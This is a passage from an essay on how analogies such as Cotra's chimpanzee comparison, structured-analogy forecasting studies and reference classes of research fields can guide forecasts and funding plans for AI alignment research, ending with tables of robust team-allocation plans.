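Barnett mainly objects that people choose comparisons selectively. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra had mentioned a comparison between training an AI and raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when small but attack you as an adult. Barnett asked why nobody chose a golden retriever. Similarly, people who worry that AI systems will learn the wrong goals often point to human evolution, when they could point to how a person learns during their lifetime.

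He allows analogies that explain an idea or give the reader a mental picture. He also allows them as members of a reference class, but considers them weak evidence until someone has searched for all the relevant cases, including those that don't fit the desired conclusion. For other uses, he would replace them with detailed arguments about the systems themselves.

The replies included these:

- Barnett had used an analogy himself. He described future AIs as being born into society and filling human-shaped roles, which made one critic think of children. Barnett answered that he had labelled the passage as a picture, not an argument.
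- An open analogy at least shows its assumptions. A technical-sounding argument can hide the same comparison, and readers then take longer to find it.
- Nobody has a detailed model of systems that don't exist yet. Extending current trends also assumes that the future will resemble the past.
- A comparison can be good for one point and bad for another, so people should judge the point. Cotra's chimpanzee shows that an animal's early behaviour can mislead its owner, but it can't show how likely this is with AI.

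One critic suggested presenting each analogy with a plausible rival and explaining which is better. Another suggested using analogies to find ideas worth checking, and checking them right away.

Barnett's complaint about selection applies more strongly to comparisons of research fields than his complaint about evidence does. Molecular biology and fusion are real fields with records, so a funder can learn something from them about how research goes. But citing the bomb project without the nuclear-powered aircraft is selective in much the same way as choosing the chimpanzee analogy over the golden retriever. Barnett's remedy, searching for all the relevant cases, is hard to follow when people disagree about which cases are relevant.

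### Structured analogies

Forecasting researchers have tested a more disciplined way to use comparisons. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, divided the work between experts and an administrator:

1. Each expert lists past cases that resemble the new one.
2. The expert rates how similar each case is.
3. The expert says which outcome of the new case would match what happened in each past case.
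4. The administrator uses these answers to make the forecast, for example by taking the outcome of the case with the highest rating.

The last step means an expert can't quietly ignore a comparison whose outcome they dislike. Green and Armstrong tested the method by asking experts to predict what the people involved in eight conflicts would decide. Experts who used only their judgement were right 32 percent of the time, little better than chance, while those who used structured analogies were right 46 percent of the time. This rose to 60 percent among experts who thought of at least two cases and had direct experience of the closest one.

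These results are encouraging, though at 46 percent, most forecasts were still wrong. The experts in the best group may also have been better forecasters in general, so their experience of a similar case may not explain the whole difference.

Gains were smaller in later tests of a simpler version, in which the experts make the final forecast themselves. Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, asked 55 experts to predict the results of two government schemes, one that subsidised laptops for students and one that taught parents about internet safety. Compared with unaided judgement, listing analogies improved accuracy by 8.4 percent, two rounds of anonymous forecasts with feedback by 27 percent, and a face-to-face discussion by 54.4 percent.

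The last figure comes from one group of five people who met over dinner. They also used analogies, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from comparing cases and how much from talking. Green and Armstrong had found that collaboration didn't help.

In *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami gave business students a disguised description of a real space mission and asked them to predict, from five ranges, how far it would achieve its objectives. The students were right 22.6 percent of the time unaided and 27.3 percent with analogies, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing. Each figure represents about 12 correct answers, from 53 students unaided and about 45 with analogies, so the improvement could easily be chance.

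Groups of students were right 57.1 percent of the time, but there were at most eight groups, and their members had already considered the same mission twice. Litsiou and colleagues also cite Green and Armstrong's analysis of their own method, structured analogies. It found that the method reduced errors by 40 percent on average across ten comparisons from three studies.

The evidence suggests that the procedure is somewhat better than unaided judgement and costs little. None of these tests involved predicting whether a research field would succeed decades later. Direct experience was one of the things that distinguished the best forecasters, but few people have worked in both alignment and another field on the list. The foundation with 20 million dollars could still use the procedure by asking a dozen such people to rate the fields separately before discussing them.

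### Choosing features first and including failures

A funder who already prefers large teams can find reasons why the Manhattan Project is the right comparison. One way to guard against this is to write down which features a comparable field should have, and how much each counts, before choosing any fields. A different person can then look for fields that match.

This works imperfectly because everyone knows how the Manhattan Project ended. Litsiou and colleagues disguised their space mission for a similar reason. The foundation could give its raters descriptions without names or outcomes, such as "a field with slow feedback, one large funder and no agreed theory", and ask which most resembles alignment. Experts might still recognise some of the fields, but they would find it harder to choose based on how each one turned out.

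The list should also include fields that failed. Davidson's main reference class was ambitious but feasible technology, which excludes anything that turned out to be impossible. He handled that separately, by giving an initial weight of 10 to 20 percent to the possibility that nobody can ever build AGI.

The same adjustment matters for alignment. If a funder initially assumes a 20 percent chance that no solution exists, the optimistic forecast falls from 26 percent to about 19 percent, and the pessimistic one stays near 3 percent. Ten years of failure also raise the chance that no solution exists from 20 to 28 percent under the optimistic forecast.

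Failed fields are easier to identify from old grant records than from memory, because a funding agency's list from 1965 includes work that nobody has mentioned since. A researcher could follow every new programme on such a list for 30 years, as Bernstein followed the 69 ciphers. The work would be slow and dull, but it would cost far less than one large alignment team.

### Matching parts of the problem

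Much of the disagreement disappears if people compare parts of alignment instead of the whole field.

| Part of alignment | Closest comparators | What they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks and monitoring | Computer security, cryptography | Pay for attacks on a few serious defences |
| Working out how a model computes | Early molecular biology | Agree on a few models to study, and check one another's results |
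| New training methods | Drug development, neural networks | Improve the tests, and try old methods again on new models |
| Theory about future systems | Theoretical physics, climate modelling | Fund rivals, and record predictions |
| Research inside companies | Bell Labs | Pay independent people to study inconvenient questions |

Recommending large teams for one row and small groups for another is not a contradiction. Separating the rows also lets people who favour different fields see that they were talking about different kinds of work.

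But splitting the problem gives a biased person more choices. With five parts and ten fields, there are 100,000 ways to assign one field to each part. The reasons for each match need to be settled before anyone looks at the fields' advice, or people can still pick the fields that support the conclusion they want.

The parts also depend on one another. A company deciding whether to release a model needs its monitoring, training and understanding of the model to work together. Good advice on each part doesn't show how to divide money among them.

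### Plans that survive a bad comparison

A funder can also stop looking for the right comparator and choose a plan that does tolerably well under several. In the example with twelve teams, a third option is to have some teams work together while others work alone.

| Plan | If scale matters | If the winner is unknown | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three agendas with four teams each | 49% | 22% | 22% |
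| Two with four teams, four with one | 39% | 31% | 31% |
| One with four teams, eight with one | 26% | 39% | 26% |
| Twelve with one team each | 11% | 46% | 11% |

The second plan is never the best if the funder knows which view is right, but its worse result under the two views is better than any other plan's worse result. If the funder thinks the two views are equally likely, the second plan has a 34.8 percent chance of success, only slightly below the concentrated plan's 35.5 percent. If the funder gives the scale view a weight between about 39 and 46 percent, the second plan has the best chance of the four.

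This argument supports mixtures only when the teams can be divided this way. If an agenda needed all twelve teams to have any chance, a mixture would achieve nothing, and the funder would have to choose one agenda. The plan also protects only against the comparisons in the table, not against a false assumption that every agenda shares.
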